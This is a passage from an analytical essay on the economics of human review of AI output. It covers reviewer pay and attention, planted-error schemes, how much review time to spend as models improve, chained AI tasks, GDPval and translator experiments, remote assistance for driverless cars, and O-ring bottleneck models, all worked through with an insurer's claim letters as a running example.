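| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

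In every row, the reviewer earns only 0.25 more by looking than by approving everything unread. The rest of her pay rewards her for the AI's accuracy. If one unit is $10, full effort costs an insurance clerk $5. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer would have to pay her $500 for each correct letter, which no firm would do when her work would prevent an average of $5 of damage per letter.

Yin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and reviewers don't mind risk. Expected pay has to be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the firm wants. Random spot checks don't lower this minimum, because a firm that checks one output in ten has to make the reward ten times as large.

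They also prove that under more complicated pay rules, pay for reviewers who don't mind risk has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), as long as it depends only on which final outputs are correct. These rules include bonuses for reaching a target accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. This bound has no upper limit either, but it grows far more slowly than 1/p. If the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold while log(1/p) only triples.

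The logarithm comes from how steeply pay must rise with accuracy. Let x be the share of final outputs that are correct. When AI errors are rare, extra effort barely changes x, so pay must rise very fast with x to make effort worthwhile. The proof shows that the slope of pay with respect to x must be at least C/(1 − x). Adding up that slope as x rises gives C × log(1/(1 − x)), and since 1 − x is never larger than p, pay must be at least C × log(1/p).

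This argument depends on the strong condition that one pay rule must work at every error rate. A firm that rewrites its rule as the AI improves can do much better. Suppose the error rate is 0.1%, and the firm pays 824 for a batch of 1,000 outputs if all of them are correct and nothing otherwise. In the simple model above, the reviewer's best choice is again an effort of 0.5, but her expected pay is about 0.5 per output instead of 500. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, a bonus ten times as large for a batch ten times as long has the same effect. But a reviewer who works exactly as hard as the firm wants still loses the whole bonus 39% of the time, and someone has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs are right.

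Paying reviewers for the errors they catch may be simpler. At an error rate of 0.1%, a payment of 500 for each real AI error the reviewer fixes also leads her to choose an effort of 0.5. The expected cost is 0.001 × 0.5 × 500, or 0.25 per output. Software companies do something similar when they pay outsiders for finding security flaws. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the payment depends on whether the AI's version was wrong, not just on final accuracy. The firm only has to verify the changes reviewers make, which is much less work than verifying every output. But it has to reset the payment whenever the error rate changes, and a reviewer would go 2,000 outputs between payments on average.

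The paradox is most serious for a firm that pays reviewers only for final accuracy. Many reviewers earn a salary and keep reading out of habit, conscientiousness or fear of blame, motives the model leaves out. The Wharton summary expresses doubt that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails. That seems plausible, but the theorems don't test it.

Selective review also lowers the reward needed to keep reviewers attentive. If a clerk reads only the insurer's low-confidence letters, where the error rate is 3% instead of 0.5%, the reward she needs for an effort of 0.5 falls from 100 to about 17. This fits the Wharton advice to prefer an AI whose weak spots people can predict over one whose rare errors are spread evenly.

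### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors. The firm shows the reviewer some AI outputs that it knows to be wrong, and pays her a bonus for each one she fixes. She knows how often this happens but not which outputs are planted, so she has to check them all. If the share of planted outputs is ρ and the bonus is b, her expected gain per output is

ρ × b × e − e²/2

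and her best choice is e = ρ × b. The AI's error rate no longer matters. With 5% planted outputs and a bonus of 10, she chooses an effort of 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per output. That is as cheap as paying for real errors, and the firm doesn't have to change the bonus as its AI improves.

Planted errors also let the insurer measure the detection rate. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would need about 20,000 letters to see how clerks handle 100 real errors, and it would have to find those errors some other way. If it plants 100 errors, it already knows where they are, and can estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points.

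Yin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people, so the results don't show whether real reviewers would behave the same way. The simulated people corrected an AI's labels for a survey about the 2020 US election and a set of protein data. Planting errors cut the budget needed to estimate a result with the same precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins. Much of that saving follows from the assumptions, because the simulated people followed the effort formula and the competing methods had to pay enough to keep effort at 0.8 without planted errors. In another simulation, people responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the firm expected, and planting errors still did better than the alternatives.

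There is some evidence that planting fake targets helps people find real ones. Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting also improves detection. Students searched for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the pictures. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that contained a T and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original pictures.

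The improvement was narrow, though. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got better at finding only that kind. A third experiment tracked students' eye movements when 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. They found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, but they didn't inspect more of each picture before deciding it was empty. They looked first at shapes that resembled the common planted target.

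This is a problem for the incentive model, in which effort is a single number that applies equally to every error. If the insurer plants wrong deductibles, its clerks may get better at finding them and still overlook a letter addressed to the wrong customer. The insurer can plant several kinds of error, but not kinds that nobody has thought of, and a new AI model may well make errors of those kinds.

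Planting known cases doesn't always beat the alternatives either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did no better at catching cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but false alarms were very rare in their experiments to begin with. For the insurer, more false alarms could mean more spoiled letters.

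### Can reviewers recognise a planted error?

The scheme fails if clerks can tell planted errors from real ones. A clerk who recognises every planted error can fix those, collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. The insurer would then measure a detection rate of 100% even if its clerks caught no real errors.

Partial recognition does less damage. The clerk's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that an ordinary letter is planted. If she puts this at 4% instead of the true 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and raising the bonus from 10 to 12.5 would restore it. Yin and colleagues simulated a gap of this size and found that their method still did better than the alternatives. But if she puts the chance at 1%, her effort falls to 0.1. The researchers didn't measure how well real reviewers can tell planted items from ordinary ones.

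Evans and colleagues inserted 100 cases, and no radiologist reported recognising any of them, which is somewhat encouraging. But these were real mammograms under invented names, and each radiologist saw only about eight over nine months. An insurer that plants 5% of its letters gives each clerk far more chances to learn what the fakes look like.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that the AI made in the past, since these look natural. This works best for a firm with plenty of recent mistakes. As the AI improves, new mistakes become scarce, and the old ones come from a model that the firm no longer uses. The firm can instead alter correct outputs by hand or by program. This provides as many errors as it wants, but making them look natural takes skill. If the change to a figure is too small to matter, a careful clerk may reasonably accept it, and if the new figure is absurd,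 she'll spot it without reading closely. The insurer also needs a reliable way to keep planted letters from reaching customers when a clerk misses the error.

### What this does to the break-even point

For the insurer, a review is worth p × d × $1,000 − $5, where p is the AI's error rate and d is the clerks' detection rate. If the clerks' detection rate falls from 80% to 50% as the AI improves, the error rate at which a review breaks even rises from 0.625% to 1%. This assumed drop is larger than the one in Wolfe's tool experiment but smaller than the one in Airport Scanner.

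At an error rate of 0.8%, an insurer that still relied on the 80% figure would expect to gain $1.40 from each review but would lose $1. The mistake is hard to notice because clerks send back mostly unchanged letters whether they are missing errors or have none to find.

The insurer could restore the old detection rate by planting errors or by paying clerks for the errors they catch. If this brought detection back to 80%, the insurer could spend up to $3 more per letter before the break-even error rate rose back to 1%. If 5% of letters were planted, reading them would cost about 26 cents of that. The remaining $2.74 would have to cover making the planted letters and paying the bonuses, and whether it is enough depends on how much attention the insurer already gets for an ordinary wage. Below an error rate of 0.5%, neither measure would make review worthwhile, because at $5 a letter even a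 clerk who caught every error would cost more than she saved.

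## More AI work behind each human check

So far, each review has covered one letter. An insurer whose AI rarely errs can also make each clerk responsible for more of the AI's work. She might spend one minute on a letter instead of five, or the AI might handle a whole claim, from reading the file to calculating the payment, before she checks any of it. Either way, she spends less time per unit of AI work, and more depends on each minute. Whether this makes her time more valuable depends on what else she could do with it, how much harm a failure would do, and whether a check at the end still finds mistakes the AI made early on.

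### How review time shrinks

Anyan Qi and Mengxin Wang study the choice between reviewing longer and starting something new in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and can start as many projects as she likes. She spends time t0 setting up a project, the AI attempts it, and she spends time t reviewing the result. The AI succeeds by itself with probability 1 − e^(−αs). Here s is the AI's scale (the logarithm of, for example, its size or computing power), and α measures how well scale turns into success at this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker repairs the result with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project therefore fails only if both of them fail, and its chance of success is

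1 − e^(−αs − t)

In the insurer's terms, the error rate p is e^(−αs) and the detection rate d is 1 − e^(−t), so the worker now buys a higher detection rate with her time. She wants as many successful projects per hour as possible, which means maximising

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t0)

Longer review makes each project safer but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time, t, satisfies t + t0 + 1 = e^(αs + t). It gets shorter as the AI improves and reaches zero when αs = ln(1 + t0), which is equivalent to p = 1/(1 + t0).

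Suppose one unit of time is ten minutes and set-up takes one unit. With these values, ten minutes of review repairs 63% of failures.

| AI succeeds alone | Best review time | Successful projects per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.5 minutes | 1.9 |
| 20% | 8.1 minutes | 2.1 |
| 40% | 3.4 minutes | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 3.0 |
| 90% | none | 5.4 |

When the AI fails half the time, a minute of review raises one project's chance of success by 5 percentage points. A minute of set-up is a tenth of the time needed to start a new project with a 50% chance of success, so both add 0.05 expected successes. If the AI gets any better, starting new projects is a better use of her time than reviewing, even though nearly half of them may still fail.

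The review cost c was a clerk's wage in the insurer's formula, but in this model it is the value of the work she could have started instead, which rises as the AI improves. Review therefore becomes less attractive both because it finds fewer errors and because it takes time from more productive work. The second reason applies only if there is more work to start. An insurer receives only as many letters as its customers send, and once the AI has answered them all, a clerk's spare hour costs only her wage.

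### Workers who overrate the AI

The worker in the table knows exactly how good the AI is. Suppose instead that she thinks α is twice its true value. She then cuts her review time too early:

| AI really succeeds | She believes | Her review time | Successful projects per hour | With accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.5 minutes | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 11% | 20% | 8.1 minutes | 2.00 | 2.01 |
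| 23% | 40% | 3.4 minutes | 2.01 | 2.17 |
| 29% | 50% | none | 1.76 | 2.29 |
| 50% | 75% | none | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When the AI's real success rate rises from 23% to 29%, her output falls by 12%, to less than she would produce without AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it happens whenever workers overrate the AI by a large enough factor, which depends on the set-up time. The loss occurs only in a middle range of capability. Once the AI actually succeeds half the time, the worker is right to skip review, so her mistaken belief no longer matters. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each project, but a better AI never makes her less productive.

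The paper is theoretical, and its evidence that people overrate AI comes from elsewhere. It cites a trial by METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, although they had worked 19% more slowly. The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much an AI helps them, but it isn't evidence for the paradox itself, because the programmers slowed down, whereas the overconfident worker in the model gets through projects faster and does them worse.

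A firm may also want more review than a worker who judges the AI accurately would choose, because the firm pays for the AI every time she starts a project. If each AI run costs a fifth of what a successful project earns the firm, the firm wants review to continue until the AI succeeds 60% of the time instead of 50%. A worker who slightly underrates the AI may then suit the firm better than one who judges it accurately.

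### When failures are expensive

A failed project in this model pays nothing and costs nothing beyond the time spent on it. That may be fair for a draft slogan, which a client can simply reject, but not for a wrong insurance payment. Qi and Wang don't consider costly failures, but adding them takes only a little arithmetic. If a failure costs F times what a success is worth, the worker maximises

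(1 − (1 + F) × e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t0)

and she should stop reviewing only when

p ≤ 1 / ((1 + F) × (1 + t0))

With the same ten-minute set-up, the AI has to succeed 50% of the time if failures lose nothing, 95% if a failure loses 9 times the value of a success, and 99.5% if it loses 99 times that value. In the last case, a worker whose AI succeeds 98% of the time should still spend about 21 minutes reviewing each project, about twice the set-up time.

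So the model doesn't show that review becomes pointless at some general level of capability. Two firms could use the same AI at the same error rate, and it might be right for one to read nothing and for the other to spend most of its workers' time on review. If a firm gives a better AI riskier work, so that 1 + F grows as fast as p shrinks, the best review time doesn't fall.

### One check for many AI steps

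The clerk can also cover more AI work in the same time if she checks several pieces at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for instance, might fetch data, analyse it and write a report. If the AI does all three in a row, she only has to check the report. The paper calls such a run of steps an AI chain.

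Each step i succeeds with probability q_i, and one failed step spoils the chain. The worker checks the final output, which takes time t, and sends the whole chain back if it is wrong. The expected human time is

t / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_k)

for a chain of k steps. The denominator is the chance that every step succeeds, so dividing by it gives the time for all the checks she has to do before one attempt passes.

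Chaining can take work away from people even where they outperform the AI. In the paper's example, a person needs 25 units of time for one step, 6 for the next and 8 for the last. The AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work on the last one takes 4 units. If each step is assigned separately to minimize human time, a person does the first two and checks the AI's work on the third, which takes 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, the person spends 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units. The person rejects about three attempts for each one accepted, but that still takes less time than doing the first two steps by hand.

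If all k steps have the same success probability q, the number of human checks per step is

1 / (k × q^k)

Longer chains spread each check over more steps but fail more often. Human work per completed step is lowest when the chain length k is near −1/ln q, where q is the probability that a step succeeds. At q = 0.9, this is 9 or 10 steps, and each check covers about 3.5 completed steps once failed attempts are counted. At q = 0.99, it is about 99 steps, and each check covers about 37. A tenfold drop in the error rate per step therefore cuts the human work per completed step roughly tenfold.

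At the best chain length, only about 37% of attempts succeed, however reliable each step is. The reviewer sends back nearly two out of three, so errors are no longer rare enough to dull her attention. With the insurer's original review cost, detection rate and loss per error, checking one of these chains would be worth about $499, compared with $11 for a letter. A human check can become more valuable as AI improves if the firm uses the improvement to build longer chains instead of making the same short jobs more reliable.

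Improvements in AI also don't save human time at a steady rate. In another of the paper's examples, a job has one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy. Until the AI's general quality, measured from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5, people do both steps, which takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does only the easy step, and human time falls gradually to about 10.3 units. Above 0.92, chaining both steps becomes the best option, and by 0.99 human time has fallen to 4.5 units. A firm that looked only at results below 0.92 would underestimate how quickly the need for human work could fall.

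### Whether a final check stays cheap and reliable

These savings depend on assumptions that get harder to believe as chains get longer. Demirer and colleagues assume that the steps fail independently, that rerunning the AI costs nothing, that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone, and that the reviewer never accepts a wrong result. They acknowledge that checking time might grow with the length of the chain, but argue that adding a step would still save time if the extra checking took less time than doing that step separately.

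That is right about the direction, but the size of the saving changes a lot. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes plus half a minute for each step in the chain, perhaps because the reviewer has to trace where the figures came from. With the best chain length in each case, the human time per step becomes:

| Success rate per step | Best chain, 5-minute check | Human time per step | Best chain, check grows with length | Human time per step |
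|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 or 10 steps | 1.4 minutes | 6 steps | 2.5 minutes |
| 99% | about 99 steps | 0.14 minutes | 27 steps | 0.9 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 steps | 0.014 minutes | 95 steps | 0.6 minutes |

If checking time is fixed, making the AI a hundred times more reliable cuts human time about a hundredfold. If checking time instead grows by half a minute per step, the same improvement cuts human time only about fourfold, and human time can't fall below half a minute per step however reliable the AI becomes. The reviewer also sees fewer errors, sending back 47% of chains in the top row but only 9% in the bottom row, so staying attentive becomes a problem again.

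Reviewers can also miss errors. Suppose a 99-step chain has a 99% success rate per step, and the reviewer catches 80% of the failed attempts. About 25% of the results she accepts will be wrong. Checking every step with the same 80% detection rate would still leave a mistake in about 18% of 99-step jobs, and would take about 100 checks instead of two. So a single final check could still be worthwhile if it catches 80% of failures. If it catches only 40%, about half of the accepted results will be wrong.

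Detection will probably get worse as each check covers more steps. If the AI took last year's deductible from the wrong table in step 3, the final letter may still look perfect. A clerk would have to open the policy to find the mistake, which is the work the single check was supposed to save. In other jobs, the final output reveals nearly every mistake. A few tests may be enough to check a program that sorts a list, however many steps the AI took to write it.

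Rerunning a chain may not help either. If the AI failed because it misunderstood the request, it will probably misunderstand it again. Repairing the one bad step might work better, but a person would have to find it first.

### How long the chains are in practice

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains by combining O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation, with records of which tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude. O*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model order them. Where people used AI, they used it for an average of 1.45 tasks in a row. These runs were longer than in 1,000 random reorderings of the same tasks, but far shorter than the 99 steps in the arithmetic above.

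Repeating the test on a catalogue of business processes, whose steps practitioners had put in order themselves, gave an average run of 1.16 steps, again longer than expected by chance. Part of the difference from O*NET comes from the labels, because only 4% of the catalogue's steps counted as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was, after the researchers accounted for differences between occupations or types of work. Whether a task two places away was done with AI made no clear difference. These associations don't prove that chaining caused the pattern, because neighbouring tasks may simply be alike. The data also don't show whether people skipped the checks between tasks, which is what would save them time. The usage records come from an index published in 2025, so today's runs may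 well be longer.

### Reviewing a day's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct estimate of checking time for long jobs. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's. On the 220 tasks analysed most closely, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a result. Checking took about a quarter as long as the job itself, far more than a small, fixed amount of time.

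They then estimated how long an expert would need if she let the AI try once, reviewed the result, and did the whole task herself if she wasn't satisfied. If w is the share of tasks on which the AI's result beat the human one, the expected time is

AI time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

The AI took only a few minutes, so nearly all of this is human time:

| Model | AI's result was better | Human time per task | Speed compared with an expert alone |
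|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 463 minutes | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 395 minutes | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 371 minutes | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 355 minutes | 1.12 times |

Human time per task fell by 23% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 because experts had to redo fewer tasks. Review time was assumed to stay at 109 minutes. Even if the AI's work never had to be redone, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, so she could work at most 3.7 times as fast as without AI. To go faster, she would have to review more quickly or leave some results unreviewed.

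If an expert asks the AI to try again until its result is good enough, the expected time is the time for one attempt and review divided by w, the chance that an attempt succeeds, as in a chain with one step. She would work at 1.39 times her speed alone with GPT-5, but at 0.46 times with GPT-4o, because she would have to read eight results on average to find a good one.

The estimates are rough. The reviewers had to compare at least two results and justify their rankings, which probably takes longer than an ordinary check. The formula also treats every result that didn't beat the expert's as useless, though many were good enough to use. Both make AI look less helpful than it was, and the models in the table are more than a year old. But the tasks came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context.

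Skipping the review would risk letting through catastrophic mistakes, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong results such as a wrong diagnosis. When other experts looked again at the results on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, which is at most about 2% of all its results. A review cost an average of $86 of expert time. If it caught 80% of catastrophic results, it would pay for itself on those alone whenever such a mistake cost more than about $6,000. Professional mistakes often cost far more or far less than that. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their own calculation.

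They also found that models won less often on longer tasks, so a firm that moves from two-hour jobs to week-long ones can expect longer reviews and more failures per review.

### Translators, consultants and better models

GDPval combines separate measurements of AI work and review, while experiments by the economist Ali Merali timed professionals working with models of different strength. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 translators and assigned each of them either one of 13 language models or none. The translators averaged 601 seconds per text without AI and 414 seconds with it. Among those with AI, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

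A tenfold increase saved slower translators 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for faster ones. The faster translators may have had less time to save, or they may have gone on checking the better drafts just as closely. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, human time per task would take more than eight years to halve. The saving was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but only 4.8% for tasks that required several steps with outside tools, and the 4.8% could be due to chance. Participants used ordinary chat interfaces with little access to tools, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems that carry out such steps themselves.

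The quality results are less encouraging for human review. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored an average of 3.5 out of 7. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. But people using the models scored about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved on the weakest models' answers but did worse than the strongest models did alone.

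Merali concludes that people actively made good answers worse. This is plausible and fits the evidence on doctors and AI, but the comparison can't fully establish it. Participants wrote their own requests, so they may have received weaker answers than the ones graded separately. Laziness also doesn't fully explain the result, because a score of 5 or more doubled participants' pay, and someone with one of the best models could probably have earned that bonus by submitting its answer unchanged.

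The two experiments' results differ on quality, since translators' grades did rise with better models. One possible reason is that a translator can compare each sentence with the original, while a consultant's report has no original. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

Later work on translation also shows why the number of corrections is a poor measure of review. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how much two groups changed machine translations of specialised texts. Translators had an average edit score of 8.0, or roughly eight edits per hundred words, and specialists in language technology scored more than ten points higher. The researchers suggest that translators are more used to editing machine output and follow its conventions. If so, part of the difference came from what each group thought worth changing rather than from the number of errors.

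The number of edits also doesn't show how long the work takes. *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes how researchers in this field measure the number of changes, the time spent and the mental effort separately. Suppose a translator takes 60 seconds to compare a hundred translated words with the original and 10 seconds to make each edit. With eight edits, she spends 140 seconds. If a better system halves the edits, she spends 100 seconds, which is only 29% less. She would still spend 60 seconds checking a translation that needed no edits.

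### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies avoid this problem by not having anyone check most of the driving. A car requests help from a remote assistant when its software has low confidence about what to do, for example about how to get past a blocked lane. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive of Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars got this help 2–4% of the time, and the company reported about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

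This result may not show how much better the cars have become, because the figures come from the two companies themselves and not every car in a fleet is on the road at once. It also depends on which workers one counts. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, far more than its remote assistants alone.

Larger fleets also need fewer assistants per car, even if the cars don't improve. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others, and the company wants enough assistants to answer every request immediately 99% of the time. A fleet of 100 cars has three requests open on average but needs about eight assistants to cover busy moments, or one for every 12 cars. A fleet of 3,000 has 90 requests open on average and needs about 112 assistants, or one for every 27 cars. The number of open requests varies less relative to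 its average in a large fleet, so assistants spend less time waiting.

This saving disappears when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at the dark lights, which led to delays. Each assistant was worth much more than on an ordinary day, but the company couldn't quickly add others.

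Remote assistants also see only the situations in which a car requests help. If a car makes a dangerous turn with high confidence, it sends no request, so hiring more assistants wouldn't prevent the mistake.

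## Human checking as the bottleneck in production

As the insurer's AI improves, each review catches fewer errors and is worth less. Some economists expect the opposite for human work in general. They argue that as machines improve at most of a job, the part people still do becomes more valuable because it is now the bottleneck, the part that limits how much the whole job can produce. Which argument applies depends on whether the person does a different task from the AI or checks the AI's work.

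### When every task has to go right

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that require many tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can ruin the result. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality q, the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done the task. If capital is left aside, the value of a product with n tasks is proportional to

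q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task adds more when the others are good.

Suppose an insurance claim involves five tasks. The AI reads the file, looks up the policy, calculates the payment and drafts the letter, while a person interviews the customer to find out what happened. A claim is worth $1,000 if all five tasks go right and nothing otherwise. The table shows how much the insurer gains if the interviewer's success rate rises from 90% to 95%. The last column shows the gain if a person who instead checks the AI's four tasks for mistakes becomes more careful and repairs 85% of faulty claims rather than 80%, assuming the interview went well.

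| AI's success rate per task | All four AI tasks right | Gain from better interviews | Gain from more careful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | $32.80 | $17.20 |
| 99% | 96.1% | $48.03 | $1.97 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | $49.80 | $0.20 |

As AI improves, good interviews become more valuable because fewer are wasted on claims the AI gets wrong, while careful checks become less valuable because there are fewer mistakes to catch. If a is the chance that the AI's part is right, a small improvement in interviewing is worth a × $1,000 per unit, and a small improvement in checking is worth (1 − a) × $1,000.

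The argument for rising returns therefore holds only if people do a different task from the AI and the AI cannot replace them in it. Even then, the gain is limited. When the AI improves from 90% to 99% per task, better interviews become worth about $15 more per claim, but any further improvement in the AI adds less than $2. After that, interviewing becomes more valuable only if claims are worth more or there are more of them.

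Kremer also assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good one, and this fits checking poorly too. Two clerks who each catch 60% of errors catch 84% between them if their misses are independent. A firm short of excellent reviewers can sometimes use a larger number of ordinary ones instead. Some breast screening programs similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram.

Checking can still meet the condition if nobody may use an output until a person has approved it. Suppose a letter is worth $30 to the insurer before the cost of errors, and the law requires a clerk to sign each one. With the earlier figures for detection, losses and review costs, a signed letter is worth $21 at an error rate of 2% and $24 at 0.5%. An unsigned letter is worth nothing, so a review is worth the same amounts. Without the law, a review would be worth $11 at the higher error rate and would lose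 $1 at the lower one. In this case the rule makes review more valuable as the AI improves. At the lower error rate, the insurer also has a reason to campaign against the rule, since without it an unread letter would be worth $25, compared with $24 for a signed one.

### Time freed for the remaining tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy.

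Giving a task to a machine can help even if the machine is no better than the person. Suppose a clerk has six hours for a claim with three tasks, and each hour she spends on a task halves her chance of getting it wrong. If she spends two hours on each, she gets each task right 75% of the time and the whole claim right 42% of the time. If a machine that also succeeds 75% of the time takes one task, she can spend three hours on each of the other two, and the whole claim goes right 57% of the time.

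Giving the same machine a second task would reduce this to 55%. The machine would have to succeed at least 78% of the time to be worth using for the second task. For the third, it would have to succeed more than 98% of the time, because the clerk would otherwise spend all six hours on that task. This fits Gans and Goldfarb's result that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. They also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together, so a job can change abruptly even when machines improve smoothly.

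They conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over part of their job. The effect on the value of an extra hour of work is less clear. In the example, automation raises that value only if the insurer has more claims for the clerk to handle. At six hours per claim, an extra hour spent on new claims adds 0.07 successful claims before automation and 0.10 afterwards. A seventh hour on the same claim raises its chance of success by 9 percentage points before automation but only 5 points afterwards, because the remaining tasks already get plenty of attention.

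Gans adds that wages become harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the last remaining task. The worker's contribution may be more valuable, but the firm also has a better alternative to hiring her.

### How far one slow task holds back output

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies the same problem for the whole US economy. In its model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The model sets σ below one, so total output stays limited even if machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts. The tasks that limit output are called weak links.

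A version with just two equally important tasks shows how this works. Let M be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work. With σ = 0.5, output is

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

| Machine work | Human work | Output | Value of a little more human work, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

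The value of human work quadruples and then stops rising, since by that point output depends almost entirely on how much people do.

Human work would also gain in value if σ were 2. Ten units of machine work would raise output to 4.3, and output would keep rising without limit as machine work grew. A little more human work would be worth about twice as much as at the start, but people's share of total income would fall from a half to about a quarter. Human work would gain nothing only if machines could do exactly the same task.

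In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds up growth, but weak links make the acceleration slow. By 2040, output is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19% higher. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated.

Their account of the past gives less reason to expect the human bottleneck to last. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US business productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) would hardly have grown since then. Much of the growth came from automating weak links. In one scenario for the future, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and labour's share of income eventually reaches 100%. In another, capital's share eventually reaches 100%. Output follows nearly the same path in both for the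 next 75 years, so for a long time growth figures alone wouldn't show which one was happening.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues apply the bottleneck argument to checking. In their model, machine work gets cheaper much faster than human checking, partly because people may wait a long time to learn whether something worked. The growing gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check determines the verifiable share, the part of AI work that people can confirm is good rather than merely plausible.

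Invented costs for the insurer's claims show how strong the effect could be:

| Machine cost per claim | Checking cost per claim | Checked claims for $1 million | Unchecked claims for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 | 11,111 | 20,000 |
| $5 | $36 | 24,390 | 200,000 |
| $0.50 | $32 | 30,769 | 2,000,000 |

The AI's cost falls by 99%, but the number of checked claims less than triples. At the costs in the bottom row, halving the AI's cost again would increase the number of checked claims by less than 1%, while halving the time per check would nearly double it.

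The same money would also buy 65 times as many claims if nobody checked them. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the checks, especially when other people bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose a wrong letter costs the insurer $200 and its customer $800. At an error rate of 2%, a $5 review prevents $16 of damage in total but saves the insurer only $3.20. The insurer therefore skips the review, even though it would leave the insurer and customer $11 better off in total. This argument for more checking applies even if checkers aren't scarce.

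The model is limited as evidence that checking will become more valuable, partly because its result depends on the assumption that checking gets cheaper more slowly than the work itself. If both got cheaper at the same rate, checking's share of the total cost wouldn't rise. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers give false confidence because they share the blind spots of the AI they check, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

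The other weakness is that part of the result holds by definition. In their account, machines can take over any task that people can measure. Suppose the insurer writes a program that compares every deductible with the policy. Checking deductibles is now machine work, and "human checking" means whatever the program can't do. The remaining checks are therefore always hard to automate, even if very few are left. The testable claim is that demand for these checks grows faster than the supply of people who can do them.

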